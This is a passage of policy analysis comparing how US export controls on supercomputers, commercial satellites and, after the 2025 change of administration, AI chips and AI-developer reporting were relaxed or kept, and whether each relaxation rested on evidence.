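Ten months later, President Bush raised the threshold from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS. His report to Congress relied on a forecast that servers running at close to 190,000 MTOPS, each with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, would be widely available by early 2002. The report named ten companies as producers.

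GAO contacted all ten and found that only Unisys was making such a server as of May 2002. Others planned to start in 2003 or later, or had no plans to, because they saw no software or customers for such a powerful machine. A market research firm reported that no 32-processor Itanium servers shipped in the first quarter of 2002.

The forecast had come from the industry. In August 2001, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, a group of computer companies and trade associations, wrote to Commerce to ask for a higher threshold. One of its two chairmen was Unisys's director of government affairs. Industry representatives told Defense officials that the new servers would flood the market, that China was the important long-term market, and that foreign competitors would capture it if the threshold was not raised. Commerce held meetings and looked at manufacturers' websites but did not formally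 assess foreign availability. Its officials told GAO that industry had made its case informally, and senior officials said the department lacked the resources for such assessments.

Commerce's own figures showed little sign of urgency. In 2001 the department received 16 licence applications for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more and approved 15, six of them for China. The Defense Department said that Japan, the other leading exporter, had sold no such systems to China, Russia or India that year. American companies were therefore making the few available sales under licence.

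Bush's report said that most US defence applications ran on computers below 190,000 MTOPS. GAO put the figure at 98% of the Defense Department's computing needs. The White House could have read this as a warning about the computers it was releasing, but its report contained little analysis of what they could do. It said they would be of little use to countries without experience in applying them, but did not mention China and Russia. Two of Clinton's reports in 2000 had acknowledged that both countries had that experience.

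The Commerce Department rejected GAO's findings. It said the review was thorough and involved all the relevant agencies, though it admitted that the market "may not have materialized as quickly as anticipated". It also denied that the industry's letter was the only prompt, noting that most of the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary forum for coordinating export controls, wanted to stop controlling computer hardware. GAO answered that the other members' threshold was still 28,000 MTOPS, and that some had complained about the United States acting alone.

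### Had clusters made the control unworkable?

The State Department replied with a stronger argument. It accepted that the president's analysis had gaps but argued that the conclusion was right, because countries could get the same computing power by clustering ordinary computers, which divide a calculation among themselves over a network. Each machine can be below the threshold while their combined power is far above it.

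GAO had already published much of the evidence for this argument. In its December 2000 audit, it called the existing control "ineffective" because people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available components, above the licensing threshold of 28,000. It found one example at a research centre in India. Another Indian facility, which Commerce had put on its list of buyers suspected of links to weapons programmes, was advertising its own cluster design.

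The remaining dispute was about how well a cluster could replace a single powerful machine. Officials at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory told GAO that clusters were easier to build than to run, because without a vendor's software the staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. An October 2001 Defense Department study found that clusters did not match the overall performance of American companies' stand-alone systems. It concluded that foreign use of clusters did not justify decontrolling all classes of high-performance computers. Within the department, however, two senior technology offices thought clusters could exceed 190,000 MTOPS and had made the controls useless, while the Defense Intelligence Agency and the Defense Technology Security Administration thought countries of concern still faced serious obstacles.

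The State Department replied that a cluster only had to be good enough to run the necessary calculations. It said that most nuclear and weapons-design calculations could run on uncontrolled computers, if slightly more slowly, and that Los Alamos and Livermore were themselves moving to networks of ordinary machines.

GAO was right about the market in 2002, as Commerce largely conceded. Later developments supported the State Department's view on whether the control could last. According to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a Congressional Research Service report, most new desktop computers in 2004 rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS. Under the 1996 rules, these computers would have needed a licence for export to a military buyer in China, and the fastest would have needed one for any buyer there.

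By the same figures, much of the increase in the limits from 1998 only kept pace with technology. In 1998 the limit for civilian buyers, 7,000 MTOPS, equalled about 17 Pentium II personal computers. In 2004 the limit of 190,000 MTOPS, set in 2002, equalled between 16 and 32 new desktops, so the civilian limit had at most roughly doubled relative to ordinary computers. For military buyers, the equivalent rose from about 5 personal computers to between 16 and 32, a real loosening of three to six times. The comparison is rough because the 2002 limit was more generous when it was new, and adding up ratings overstates what a cluster can do.

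But the evidence published by January 2002 supported only part of that month's increase. The 70,000-MTOPS clusters that GAO described exceeded the earlier limit of 28,000, which was a good reason to raise it, but not the limit of 85,000 already in force. Faster clusters had probably appeared since, and the president's report could have documented them, but it said only that the government would assess the effect of clustering in a later review. By the definitions used here, the January 2002 increase was dilution. The State Department made the best argument for the increase, that the control had failed, six months later in reply to an auditor.

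Whether the increases did harm is much less certain. Thompson cited a House select committee's 1999 finding that China was using American-made computers to design, model and test nuclear weapons. In 2001, the Energy Department's nuclear security agency concluded that computers of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to China's weapons designers. That threshold is far below 85,000, so if these machines helped China, the earlier increases probably did most of the damage. No public assessment appears to have measured what tier 3 countries gained.

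### The formula that replaced MTOPS

By 2000 hardly anyone defended MTOPS as a measure. It depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and ignored how quickly a computer could fetch data from memory or pass it between processors. In 1997 a group of officials, company experts and academics had found that the performance of delivered systems varied by a factor of two relative to their ratings. The Commerce Department said it could not drop the measure on its own because the 1998 act specified it.

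The State Department doubted that a better measure would be found. It told GAO in 2002 that agencies and industry had been looking for one for over 15 years. It also said that Wassenaar members would not accept a control based on a leading alternative, an adjusted count of gigaflops (billions of calculations per second on numbers with decimal points). In 2004 Commerce convened a panel of experts, as GAO had recommended, and the panel chose a similar formula, Adjusted Peak Performance. By January 2006 Wassenaar had adopted a teraflops standard too.

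The new formula counts trillions of such calculations per second and gives extra weight to vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once. The White House said the formula separated specially ordered supercomputers from ordinary commercial systems better than MTOPS had. Bush set the new threshold at 0.75 weighted teraflops in February 2006, and the implementing rule in the Federal Register (2006) took effect on 24 April. Performance thresholds became prominent again when the US government restricted AI chips.

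GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that Bush had again not fully met any of the three requirements in justifying the new threshold. Agencies had compared many computer systems but could not document why they chose 0.75 over other levels. They also relied on the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers based on figures that owners and makers report themselves. Commerce and Defense said they had compared the ranking with Defense test results and found them consistent, but they did not document how many systems they had checked. Since 2002 Commerce had licensed 29 computers on extensive conditions. All but one could now go to China, India or Russia without a licence or conditions, and the president's report did not mention them.

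### Why neither the election nor the statute changed the direction

In March 2001, Republican senators criticised Clinton's increases to the threshold. Within a year, a Republican president more than doubled it, with a weaker case on availability than Clinton had made in 1999. Both presidents faced the same pressures, because chips kept getting faster and the same industry wanted the same market. Anyone who expected the critics' party to tighten the threshold after winning the election would have been wrong.

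Congress kept the statute even as presidents relaxed the control it was meant to protect. McLoughlin and Fergusson record that in May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the 1998 act's computer provisions. The requirement to justify each increase in the threshold stayed in force, and presidents continued to fail to meet it. In 2002 GAO had suggested that Congress consider requiring full compliance before any change to the threshold. GAO later listed the suggestion as "Closed – Not Implemented".

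Congress may be partly at fault for requiring an analysis of "all" potential military uses. The Defense Department said in 2006 that there were too many military applications, and computing changed too quickly, for anyone to analyse every potential use. That objection is fair, but the administration never told Congress that the task was impractical or asked for a narrower one. It could raise the threshold even if the report it submitted was incomplete.

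The lack of a consequence also left Commerce free to decide how much proof to require. It accepted the computer makers' informal forecast about Itanium servers. But GAO found that Commerce rejected semiconductor equipment makers' claim that foreign competitors were selling to controlled destinations, even after the equipment makers produced evidence of the sales.

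## Commercial satellite export controls, 1992 to 2014

The State Department handed the licensing of American commercial satellites to the Commerce Department in two steps, in October 1992 and late 1996. Congress returned it to the State Department in March 1999, and new rules in 2014 moved many satellites back to Commerce. No newly elected president made any of these changes.

State licenses items on the US Munitions List, which covers weapons and other military goods, and can refuse an export on national security or foreign policy grounds alone. Commerce licenses dual-use goods, which have both civil and military uses, and weighs trade as well as security. Commerce had 90 days to act, while State had no deadline and fewer staff, according to the Arms Control Association's *Congress Returns Export Control Over Satellites to State Department*.

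Which department licensed a satellite also affected which sanctions applied to it. When the United States penalised China in 1993 for supplying missile equipment to Pakistan, it stopped approving exports of satellites on State's list but not of those on Commerce's list.

### How satellites left the Munitions List

In November 1990 President George H. W. Bush ordered officials to take dual-use items off the Munitions List unless this would jeopardise significant national security interests. State, Defense, Commerce and other agencies spent the next 16 months deciding which items to move. For satellites, they identified nine militarily sensitive characteristics, including encryption, resistance to jamming, direct links between satellites and protection against radiation from a nuclear explosion. About half of commercial satellites had none of the nine, and control of their export moved to Commerce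 in October 1992.

Commerce wanted the other half too. It argued that commercial satellites were by definition not munitions and that US allies already treated them as dual-use goods. Manufacturers agreed, adding that Commerce was more predictable and that some of the nine characteristics were no longer unique to military satellites. Both houses of Congress had also passed bills in 1990 and 1992 to move communications satellites to Commerce, according to an official's testimony published by SpaceNews.

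A second group of officials nevertheless recommended leaving the sensitive satellites with State, and the secretary of state agreed. Commerce appealed to President Clinton, who overruled them. The administration announced the transfer in March 1996 and published the rules that autumn. Commerce later said the decision was based on the departments' unanimous recommendation, but GAO pointed out in January 1997 that they had all agreed only after the president decided.

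As safeguards, the new rules required a licence for every destination except Canada and let the other agencies outvote Commerce on an application. Officials said they were changing the procedure and not the policy on who could buy. But in June 1998 GAO told Congress that the Defense Department had lost influence over decisions, that Congress no longer had to be notified of sales, and that the extra controls did not cover the satellites moved earlier. GAO later examined 43 launch campaigns in China, Russia and Ukraine. Eight, all licensed by Commerce between 1994 and 1997, lacked three of the five standard conditions for protecting technology.

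The 1992 transfer came close to evidence-led relaxation, because officials first examined what each feature could do for a foreign military. The 1996 transfer was closer to dilution. The arguments for it were mostly about who bought satellites and how allies classified them, and the new safeguards only partly replaced the old ones.

### The launch failures in China

American companies often launched satellites on Chinese rockets, which were cheap but unreliable.

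Explosions destroyed American-built satellites in 1992, January 1995 and February 1996. The Congressional Research Service's *China* (2003) describes what followed. Insurers wanted to know the causes, and the manufacturers helped investigate. This was a security problem because rockets and ballistic missiles share much of their technology. The CIA compared 11 categories of that technology and found that six were the same, four were similar, and only the warhead was unique to missiles.

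After the 1995 explosion, the manufacturer Hughes spent months working with Chinese engineers. According to the Defense Department, Hughes showed them serious flaws in how they modelled the aerodynamic loads on the rocket's nose cone. A single Commerce licensing officer cleared Hughes's report for release to China without consulting Defense or State.

After the 1996 explosion, another manufacturer, Loral, chaired a committee that reviewed China's investigation. Its members interviewed more than 100 Chinese engineers and technicians with no US official monitoring them, and produced over 200 pages of data and analysis. The committee gave its report to China before Loral consulted the State Department's licensing officials. Loral agreed to a $20 million settlement in 2002 without admitting or denying the charges. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, settled for $32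 million in 2003 and acknowledged that the offences were serious.

The dates only partly support the critics who blamed the transfer to Commerce. Loral's committee met in April and May 1996, months before the second transfer took effect, and its work already required a licence from State. The rules published that autumn clarified that companies needed State's permission to analyse a failed launch. The Hughes case is better evidence for the critics, since Commerce had licensed that satellite and Defense had monitored neither the launch nor the investigation.

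The Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012), which later supported relaxing the control, blurs this distinction. It says that no US monitors were present at the launches that led to the violations because the satellites were under Commerce's rules. But in 1998 a Defense official gave the Senate a list of three unmonitored launches that did not include the February 1996 launch.

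Officials also disagreed about the harm. A Defense Department agency concluded in 1997 that Loral and Hughes had significantly improved the guidance of China's nuclear missiles, while the CIA's analysis at the time found no proliferation concerns. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in 1999 that it had no evidence of American technology in the long-range missiles China had already deployed. It thought that help from other foreign sources was probably more important, but that the American information could still improve China's present and future missiles. China later reported 28 successful launches in a row, which could be due to American advice, China's own repairs or both.

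### Congress takes the decision away from the president

In April 1998 the *New York Times* reported that the Justice Department was investigating Loral and Hughes. On 20 May the House voted 414 to 7 to bar Americans from investigating Chinese launch failures, and 364 to 54 to ban satellite exports to China. In September, House and Senate negotiators rejected the export ban but agreed to return satellite licensing to the State Department. Clinton signed the result into law in October as part of the fiscal 1999 defence act.

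The satellite provisions are in U.S. Congress's *Public Law 105-261, Strom Thurmond NDAA for FY 1999, Sections 1511-1522* (1998). Section 1513 moved every satellite on the Commerce Department's list back to the Munitions List from 15 March 1999, along with related items such as fuel and test equipment. Section 1514 required a State Department licence for any American help in investigating a failed foreign launch. It also required the Defense Department to monitor foreign launches at the exporter's expense, except launches in, or by nationals of, NATO countries and other major allies.

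Section 1514 directly addressed what Hughes and Loral had done. Section 1513 went much further because it covered hardware as well as advice, and buyers in every country, including allies.

The law passed before the Cox committee, a House investigation led by Representative Cox of California, had approved its report, although the Departments of Defense and State attribute the law to the committee's findings. The House created the committee in June 1998, a month after its votes on satellites, and the committee approved its classified report on 30 December. The report therefore could not have influenced the law's negotiators, though the committee's hearings may have. The public version, the House Select Committee's *U.S. National Security and Military/Commercial Concerns with the People's Republic of China* (1999), appeared the following May. On satellites, it called on the executive branch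 to carry out the act already passed.

The scandal explains the timing of the reversal better than the 1994 elections do. Clinton was president both when satellites moved to Commerce in 1996 and when they moved back. The earlier bills favouring Commerce had passed under Democrats, and Republicans won both chambers of Congress in 1994, which may have made a reversal more likely. But many House Democrats voted for the reversal, and the Cox committee's five Republicans and four Democrats approved its report unanimously.

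A year earlier, Congress had required presidents to submit evidence before raising the computer threshold but had left the decision to them. It gave them no such discretion over satellites, which became the only dual-use goods that the law required the government to control as weapons. A president could not relax the control even on satellites that had become commonplace, so the law prevented evidence-led relaxation as well as dilution. The restriction remained in place after the presidency changed parties in 2001 and 2009.

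### Did the control hurt American satellite makers?

Overseas sales of American satellites fell from $1.06 billion in 1998 to $637 million in 1999, according to Commerce Department figures in RCR Wireless's *Satellite export may shift back to Commerce*. By then a bipartisan group in Congress was trying to reverse the transfer.

The 40% fall is weak evidence of the control's effect. The law took effect in mid-March and exempted exports that Commerce had already licensed and applications already submitted. Satellite sales also vary widely because each contract is so large. China had agreed to pay $200 million for one Loral satellite in 1997, so two such contracts would account for almost the whole drop. Some buyers may have avoided American suppliers because they expected delays, but a single year's total cannot show how many.

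A decline in market share over a longer period would be more informative, but it would not establish the cause either. The Departments of Defense and State noted that foreign manufacturers had become more proficient over the same years, so American companies would probably have lost some business anyway. Separate sanctions also restricted trade with China. After the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown, launching an American satellite in China required a presidential waiver, whichever department issued the licence. From September 2001, missile sanctions blocked all satellite exports to China for several years.

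The evidence is better on how the control could drive customers away. A foreign satellite containing even a minor American part on the Munitions List needed US permission each time it was re-exported. The two departments reported that foreign manufacturers were developing satellites without American parts to avoid this requirement. They called these satellites "ITAR-free", after the International Traffic in Arms Regulations that govern the Munitions List. Small American suppliers were especially vulnerable, because a customer could replace a connector more easily than a whole satellite. The departments' findings did not include an estimate of the value of the lost sales, so they are stronger evidence that the control did harm than of how much harm it did.

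The same rule sometimes worked as intended. China had recently tried to buy a complete constellation of European imaging satellites, and American re-export law blocked the sale because the satellites contained US technology. But the rule also discouraged foreign companies from using American parts, and as more of them switched suppliers, the United States could block fewer sales.

### What the section 1248 report examined

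In October 2009, section 1248 of the defence act for fiscal 2010 directed the Defense and State Departments to assess the risks of taking satellites off the Munitions List. Congress asked which technologies could safely come off the list, how other countries controlled them and what safeguards would prevent their diversion. In an interim report in May 2011, the departments found the risk of removing commercial communications satellites manageable (Space Daily, *Satellite Industry Applauds Interim Assessment Of Satellite Export Control Policy*, 2011). The final report followed in 2012.

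Specialists from several agencies, including the intelligence community and NASA, considered how much military advantage each item gave and whether buyers could get it outside the United States. They then replaced broad descriptions with technical limits where they could. The existing list covered any part specifically modified for a satellite, so a solar panel for a television satellite faced much the same controls as a military imaging satellite. The report proposed this division:

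| Item | Could move to Commerce | Would stay on the Munitions List |
|---|---|---|
| Communications satellites | Those without classified components | Those with classified components or a purely military or intelligence mission |
| Imaging satellites | Those below set performance limits | Those above the limits, such as most optical satellites with an aperture over 0.35 metres |
| Parts | Those common to civilian satellites | Those unique to the satellites still on the list |
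| Services | None of the launch services reviewed | Help with foreign launches and failure investigations, even for satellites that had moved |

The report warned that, without suitable controls, the items in the middle column could significantly improve the military potential of a country with little experience in space. It argued that many of them were available from foreign suppliers, so American controls stricter than everyone else's would not keep them from such a country. Commerce's licensing rules could manage the remaining risk.

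The departments proposed an exception that would remove the need for many individual licences for exports to 36 allied and partner countries. The licensing record supported the proposal. In 2011 the Defense Department reviewed 1,935 licence applications for satellite parts going to these countries. It approved 95.7% without extra conditions and about 4% with them. Only 0.3%, roughly six applications, were refused or returned for lack of information.

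The departments, however, proposed a presumption of denial for licences to export to China and other countries under US arms embargoes. Commerce's rules normally let a foreign company re-export a product without a US licence if controlled American parts make up less than 25% of its value, but this allowance would not apply to exports to those countries. A European satellite with even one specially designed American connector would need a US licence to go to China. The departments also wanted to bar American parts from satellites launched on Chinese rockets until China curbed its missile exports.

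The report is less convincing on launch monitoring. It concludes that monitoring prevented a repeat of the 1996 violations because Defense monitored more than 100 launches in about ten years with no known unauthorised transfers. But none of these launches put an American satellite on a Chinese rocket, so monitoring was never tested in the situation that had caused the scandal. The departments' criticism of the law's inflexible monitoring rules is stronger. The law required the government to monitor the security of a table built to hold a satellite in Russia, but not American companies' discussions with Russian engineers about modifying a rocket engine.

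The report also came from an administration with a stake in the outcome. The administration had begun a wider reform of export controls in 2010, and the report recommended returning power to the president. That is a reason to check the report's claims about foreign availability, which its main findings state without listing suppliers or quantities. Still, the report gave its reasoning item by item, identified risks that weighed against its own proposal and said which safeguards would address them. By the definitions used here, it supports an evidence-led relaxation.

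### Why the second relaxation was better protected

In May 2012 the House passed a defence bill with a provision allowing the reform. The Space Review reported that some observers still doubted it would succeed, remembering earlier failures. Congress restored the president's discretion in the final defence act for fiscal 2013, and the new rules followed in 2014.

The 1996 transfer of the more sensitive satellites had lasted less than two and a half years. Clinton had made it over the objections of officials at State and Defense, and critics could cite their warnings once the scandal broke. In 2012 those two departments wrote the case for relaxation themselves, at Congress's request, so anyone who wanted to reverse it would have to explain what the departments had got wrong.

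The proposal also kept the controls most relevant to the events of 1995 and 1996. A company that wanted to advise China on a failed rocket would still need State's permission, even if Commerce licensed the satellite. If the company gave the advice anyway, Congress could punish it or tighten the rules on advice without putting every commercial satellite back on the Munitions List.

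## What the 2025 change of US administration did to AI rules

When Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025, he inherited at least five AI controls from President Biden. By June his administration had dropped two and kept three. All five decisions followed the same election, so a change of party cannot by itself explain why the administration dropped some controls and kept others.

| Control | Legal form | On 20 January 2025 | By June 2025 |
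|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties for AI developers | Executive Order 14110 | In force since October 2023 | Revoked |
| AI Safety Institute | Government office without its own statute | Testing models under voluntary agreements | Kept and renamed |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Agency rule | Compliance due on 15 May | Unenforced |
| Due Diligence Rule | Agency rule | In force since 16 January | Kept |
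| Chip controls on China | Agency rules | In force since October 2022 | Kept and extended |

The comparison covers only five cases, and these controls differ in several ways at once, so it is better at ruling out explanations than at proving one.

### The order Trump revoked on his first day

Biden signed Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Its main control applied to companies developing the most powerful AI models. A company that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations) had to report to the government on the training, how it protected the model's weights and how the model performed in safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those too. The order did not require a licence to train or release a model. The order also required federal agencies to appoint chief AI officers and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the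 Commerce Department's measurement agency, to write guidance on generative AI.

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI within hours of his inauguration. It was on a long list of Biden policies that he called "unpopular, inflationary, illegal, and radical", and he gave no separate reason for revoking it. The 2024 Republican platform had promised the repeal, and business groups such as the US Chamber of Commerce had criticised the order from the start. Voters seem to have been more supportive. In a 2023 poll by the AI Policy Institute, which favours AI regulation, 69% of voters backed the order, including 64% of Republicans.

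Order 14179, which followed on 23 January, required officials to review everything the government had done under the old order. They had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with a new aim of American dominance in AI, so finished work survived unless an official found a conflict. Agencies kept their chief AI officers, and the April 2025 rules on the government's own use of AI kept some of the earlier protections.

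The reporting duty ended because no agency rule required it. BIS had proposed such a rule in September 2024 but had not finalized it when Biden left office.

### The AI Safety Institute becomes a centre for standards

The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute inside NIST shortly after Biden signed his order. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, agreed to give it access to major new models before and after their public release. Both agreements were voluntary. The institute was legally the weakest of the five controls because no statute established it.

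The first director of the US AI Safety Institute, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that earlier officials had used security as a pretext for regulation. The centre was to focus on demonstrable dangers, such as AI that helps people carry out cyberattacks or make biological or chemical weapons. Lutnick also told it to assess foreign AI systems and resist foreign rules that burden American companies, both of which suited the new administration's priorities.

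Testing continued under the new name. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic described joint security work with the centre, and the centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It was still part of NIST in 2026, when *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) proposed giving it a much larger testing role.

The institute's survival fits Foster's argument that a policy's supporters matter more than its legal form. The institute imposed no duty on companies, so they had little reason to want it closed, and a government competing with China could use people able to evaluate Chinese models. Voluntary testing is a weaker protection than the reporting duty was, since a developer can stop taking part.

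### What the AI Diffusion Rule would have required

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025. Earlier chip controls had focused on China and other countries of concern, so Chinese companies could still get chips, or the use of them, through third countries. The new rule extended licensing to the whole world and sorted countries into three tiers.

According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, tier 1 covered 18 allies, including Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, which could buy advanced chips almost without restriction. Tier 3 covered China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes, and BIS would apply a presumption of denial to their applications. Most other countries were in tier 2, where buyers could generally expect approval up to a cap. A government could get its cap raised by reaching an understanding with the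 United States, and a company could build beyond the cap if it met security standards and reported on its operations.

Small orders needed no licence, up to a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 26.9 million per customer each year. TPP multiplies a chip's peak calculation rate by the length of the numbers it works on. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts Nvidia's H100 chip at 15,832 TPP, so the allowance covered about 1,700 of them. It would have covered only roughly 500 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, which rate about 54,000 each. Over time, the allowance would have covered less and less of the equipment that unrestricted buyers were installing, as happened with the fixed supercomputer thresholds of the 1990s.

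Another provision was meant to keep most computing power in friendly countries. Tier 1 companies with permission to exceed the tier 2 caps had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in tier 1. A company with 400,000 chips could therefore have placed no more than 100,000 elsewhere.

The rule also restricted exports of model weights, which no US export rule had done before. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's 2023 order. Nobody could send such weights to tier 3 countries. In tier 2 countries, only companies headquartered in tier 1 could store them, and only in data centres that met strict security standards.

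Models whose weights anyone can download were exempt. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* points out that closed models less powerful than the best of these open models were also exempt. Each release of a stronger open model would therefore have exempted some closed models, a mechanism the supercomputer thresholds lacked.

### Eighteen months without enforcement or repeal

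On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it was abandoning the rule. It wrote that the requirements "would have stifled American innovation" and damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, called Biden's AI policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive". BIS did not discuss whether abandoning the rule would make it easier for Chinese companies to use American chips in tier 2 countries, one of the risks the rule addressed.

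The rule itself stayed in the regulations. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether Commerce should have submitted the announcement to Congress. Commerce replied that it had only begun to rescind the rule and had told the public how it would use its enforcement discretion.

GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision issued in May, found that the planned repeal in the announcement was not yet a final action, because Commerce had taken none of the steps needed to complete it, but that the refusal to enforce the rule was final. The refusal applied to every exporter and suspended duties that were still law. GAO contrasted this with a 2023 decision to delay penalties on student borrowers, who still owed their payments and continued to accrue interest. It concluded that Commerce should have sent the non-enforcement policy to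 both houses of Congress and to GAO before it took effect. The decision did not restore the rule. Congress could have overturned the policy only by passing a resolution, which Trump could have vetoed.

BIS can change export rules without asking for public comment, so procedure does not explain why the repeal took so long. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) records that the bureau formally rescinded most of another inherited rule, on civilian firearms exports, in September 2025. In February 2026, BIS sent the White House a rule on the government's AI plans, but it withdrew the text in March. The project's official description included rescinding parts of the Diffusion Rule, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

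Officials probably disagreed about the replacement rule. When BIS announced it in November 2026, the bureau described the text as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this wording as a sign that agencies were split over whether to issue the rule at all.

The November 2026 rule formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, but Morrison Foerster notes that it kept a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of US controls over certain foreign-made chips. It also introduced two narrower controls:

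- Exporters need a licence to supply a foreign data centre that gives Chinese or other restricted companies access to more than 12 million TPP, which is about 758 H100s.
- They need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is a US-headquartered company and they report the shipment.

The first threshold applies to computing power made available to restricted companies across linked data centres, so a data centre with no such customers could exceed 12 million TPP many times over without triggering the new control. WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low because the Diffusion Rule's licence-free allowance was more than twice as large, but that allowance applied to shipments to one customer in a year.

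During the eighteen-month gap, Chinese companies could apparently rent advanced chips that they were not allowed to buy. The National Law Review describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips, partly to supply these customers. BIS now says its 2023 rules already covered some of these arrangements, but Morrison Foerster considers that contestable. The trade began before May 2025, so the rescission did not create it. But the tier 2 caps might have limited its growth, and a later rule cannot undo what Chinese companies learned or built with rented chips.

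By the definitions used here, the May 2025 decision diluted US chip controls. BIS removed a protection without showing that the risk had fallen, and promised a replacement without saying what it would contain. In November 2026 the same administration restricted the routes through third countries that it had left open. This supports Biden's view of the problem but not necessarily his remedy, because controls on particular customers and high-risk destinations may solve it with less burden than requiring licenses for exports to most of the world.

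### Why the chip controls on China stayed

BIS introduced its main chip controls on China in October 2022 to slow the country's military modernisation. They restricted advanced chips and the equipment for making them. BIS defined advanced chips by their processing power and by how fast they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia then sold versions of its chips with slower connections in China. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection-speed test and extended the licence requirement to companies headquartered in China, wherever they took delivery. BIS later described the 2023 rules as reinforcing its limits on China's ability to buy and manufacture chips "critical for military advantage".

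The new administration left these rules in place and restricted additional chips in April 2025. When BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, the older requirements continued to apply. Just before the November 2026 rule, they covered shipments to about 40 countries and to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

The 2022 rules survived partly because repealing them would have meant abandoning an approach that Trump and his party had helped to start. In 2020, during his first term, BIS extended US controls to certain foreign-made goods destined for the Chinese company Huawei. The 2022 rules went much further in the same direction.

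Repealing the China controls would also have had more immediate effects than shelving the Diffusion Rule. By 2025 the China controls had kept chips from Chinese buyers for more than two years, and lifting them would have allowed those sales at once. Shelving the Diffusion Rule before its compliance date removed no restriction that exporters were already following, so opponents of the decision had fewer concrete effects to cite.

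The administration later relaxed the China controls to allow some advanced chips to be sold to Chinese customers. It kept the licence requirement in the regulations but changed how officials judged applications.

### Gupta and Reddie: nobody had defined the harm

Gupta and Reddie, both at the University of California, Berkeley, think the Diffusion Rule was easy to discard because the government had never decided what its AI controls were supposed to prevent. Biden's 2023 order mentioned dangers such as AI help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, but whether a company had to report depended on how much computing power it used in training. The chip controls and the Diffusion Rule also relied on computing power, which is easier for officials to measure than a user's intentions.

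Gupta and Reddie argue that computing power gradually became the objective instead of a rough measure of danger. The government had no agreed test for when an AI system becomes a weapon, so nobody could show that a particular threshold was too low or too high. The debate moved to things people could measure or bargain over, such as lost sales and relations with other countries. Commerce could then justify rescinding the rule by citing burdens and diplomacy, without discussing any specific misuse, because, they write, "no stable evidentiary burden constrained its reversal".

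Gupta and Reddie also argue that computing power is a poor guide to military danger. Ukrainian forces use targeted models roughly 1,000 times smaller than the smallest large language models, on hardware about 14 times less powerful than Nvidia's H200. Chinese companies have trained leading language models on chips that complied with US export rules. Gupta and Reddie accept that computing power matters, but they want the government to set its thresholds by testing what AI systems can do, with CAISI designing and overseeing the tests. A cyber test, for instance, would record how often and how quickly a system produces a working attack on software in an isolated environment. If a system succeeded using mid-range chips, Commerce would have to revise its chip thresholds.

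A later episode supports their claim that security controls become bargaining material. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to businesses they own at least half of, to stop diversion through subsidiaries. Less than two months later it suspended the change for a year because of trade negotiations with China. Miller & Chevalier do not suggest that the risk of diversion had fallen in the meantime.

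But the missing definition cannot explain why the administration kept some controls and dropped others. The chip controls on China used the same kind of threshold and left the harm just as vague, yet they survived. At most, vagueness made each control easier to drop once the government had another reason to drop it.

A definition probably would not have forced Commerce to produce evidence either. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most BIS decisions from ordinary court review, however precisely anyone defines the harm. Congress had tried something close to Gupta and Reddie's remedy for supercomputers, and presidents raised the threshold without completing the assessments Congress required. A definition would have given critics a clear question to ask in May 2025, but Commerce could still have declined to answer it.

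### Industry, allies and the outgoing government's last week

Companies had a strong interest in removing the Diffusion Rule. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reports that Nvidia opposed it from the day it was announced. In April 2025 seven Republican senators asked Lutnick to withdraw it, complaining of "burdensome constraints on US companies". Industry pressure helps to explain the decision, but it was not sufficient on its own. The administration kept and initially tightened the chip controls on China, although Nvidia lost sales because of those too. The November 2026 rule also requires chip sellers to find out who their customers' customers are.

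The senators also warned of a security risk, that countries unable to buy enough American chips would turn to cheap Chinese ones or develop their own. BIS could have tested this claim about foreign availability by assessing how many comparable chips Chinese companies could supply to tier 2 countries, but it published no such assessment. On the day it dropped the rule, BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could violate US export controls. If buyers heeded that warning, they would have been less likely to switch to Huawei, which weakens the senators' case for removing the caps.

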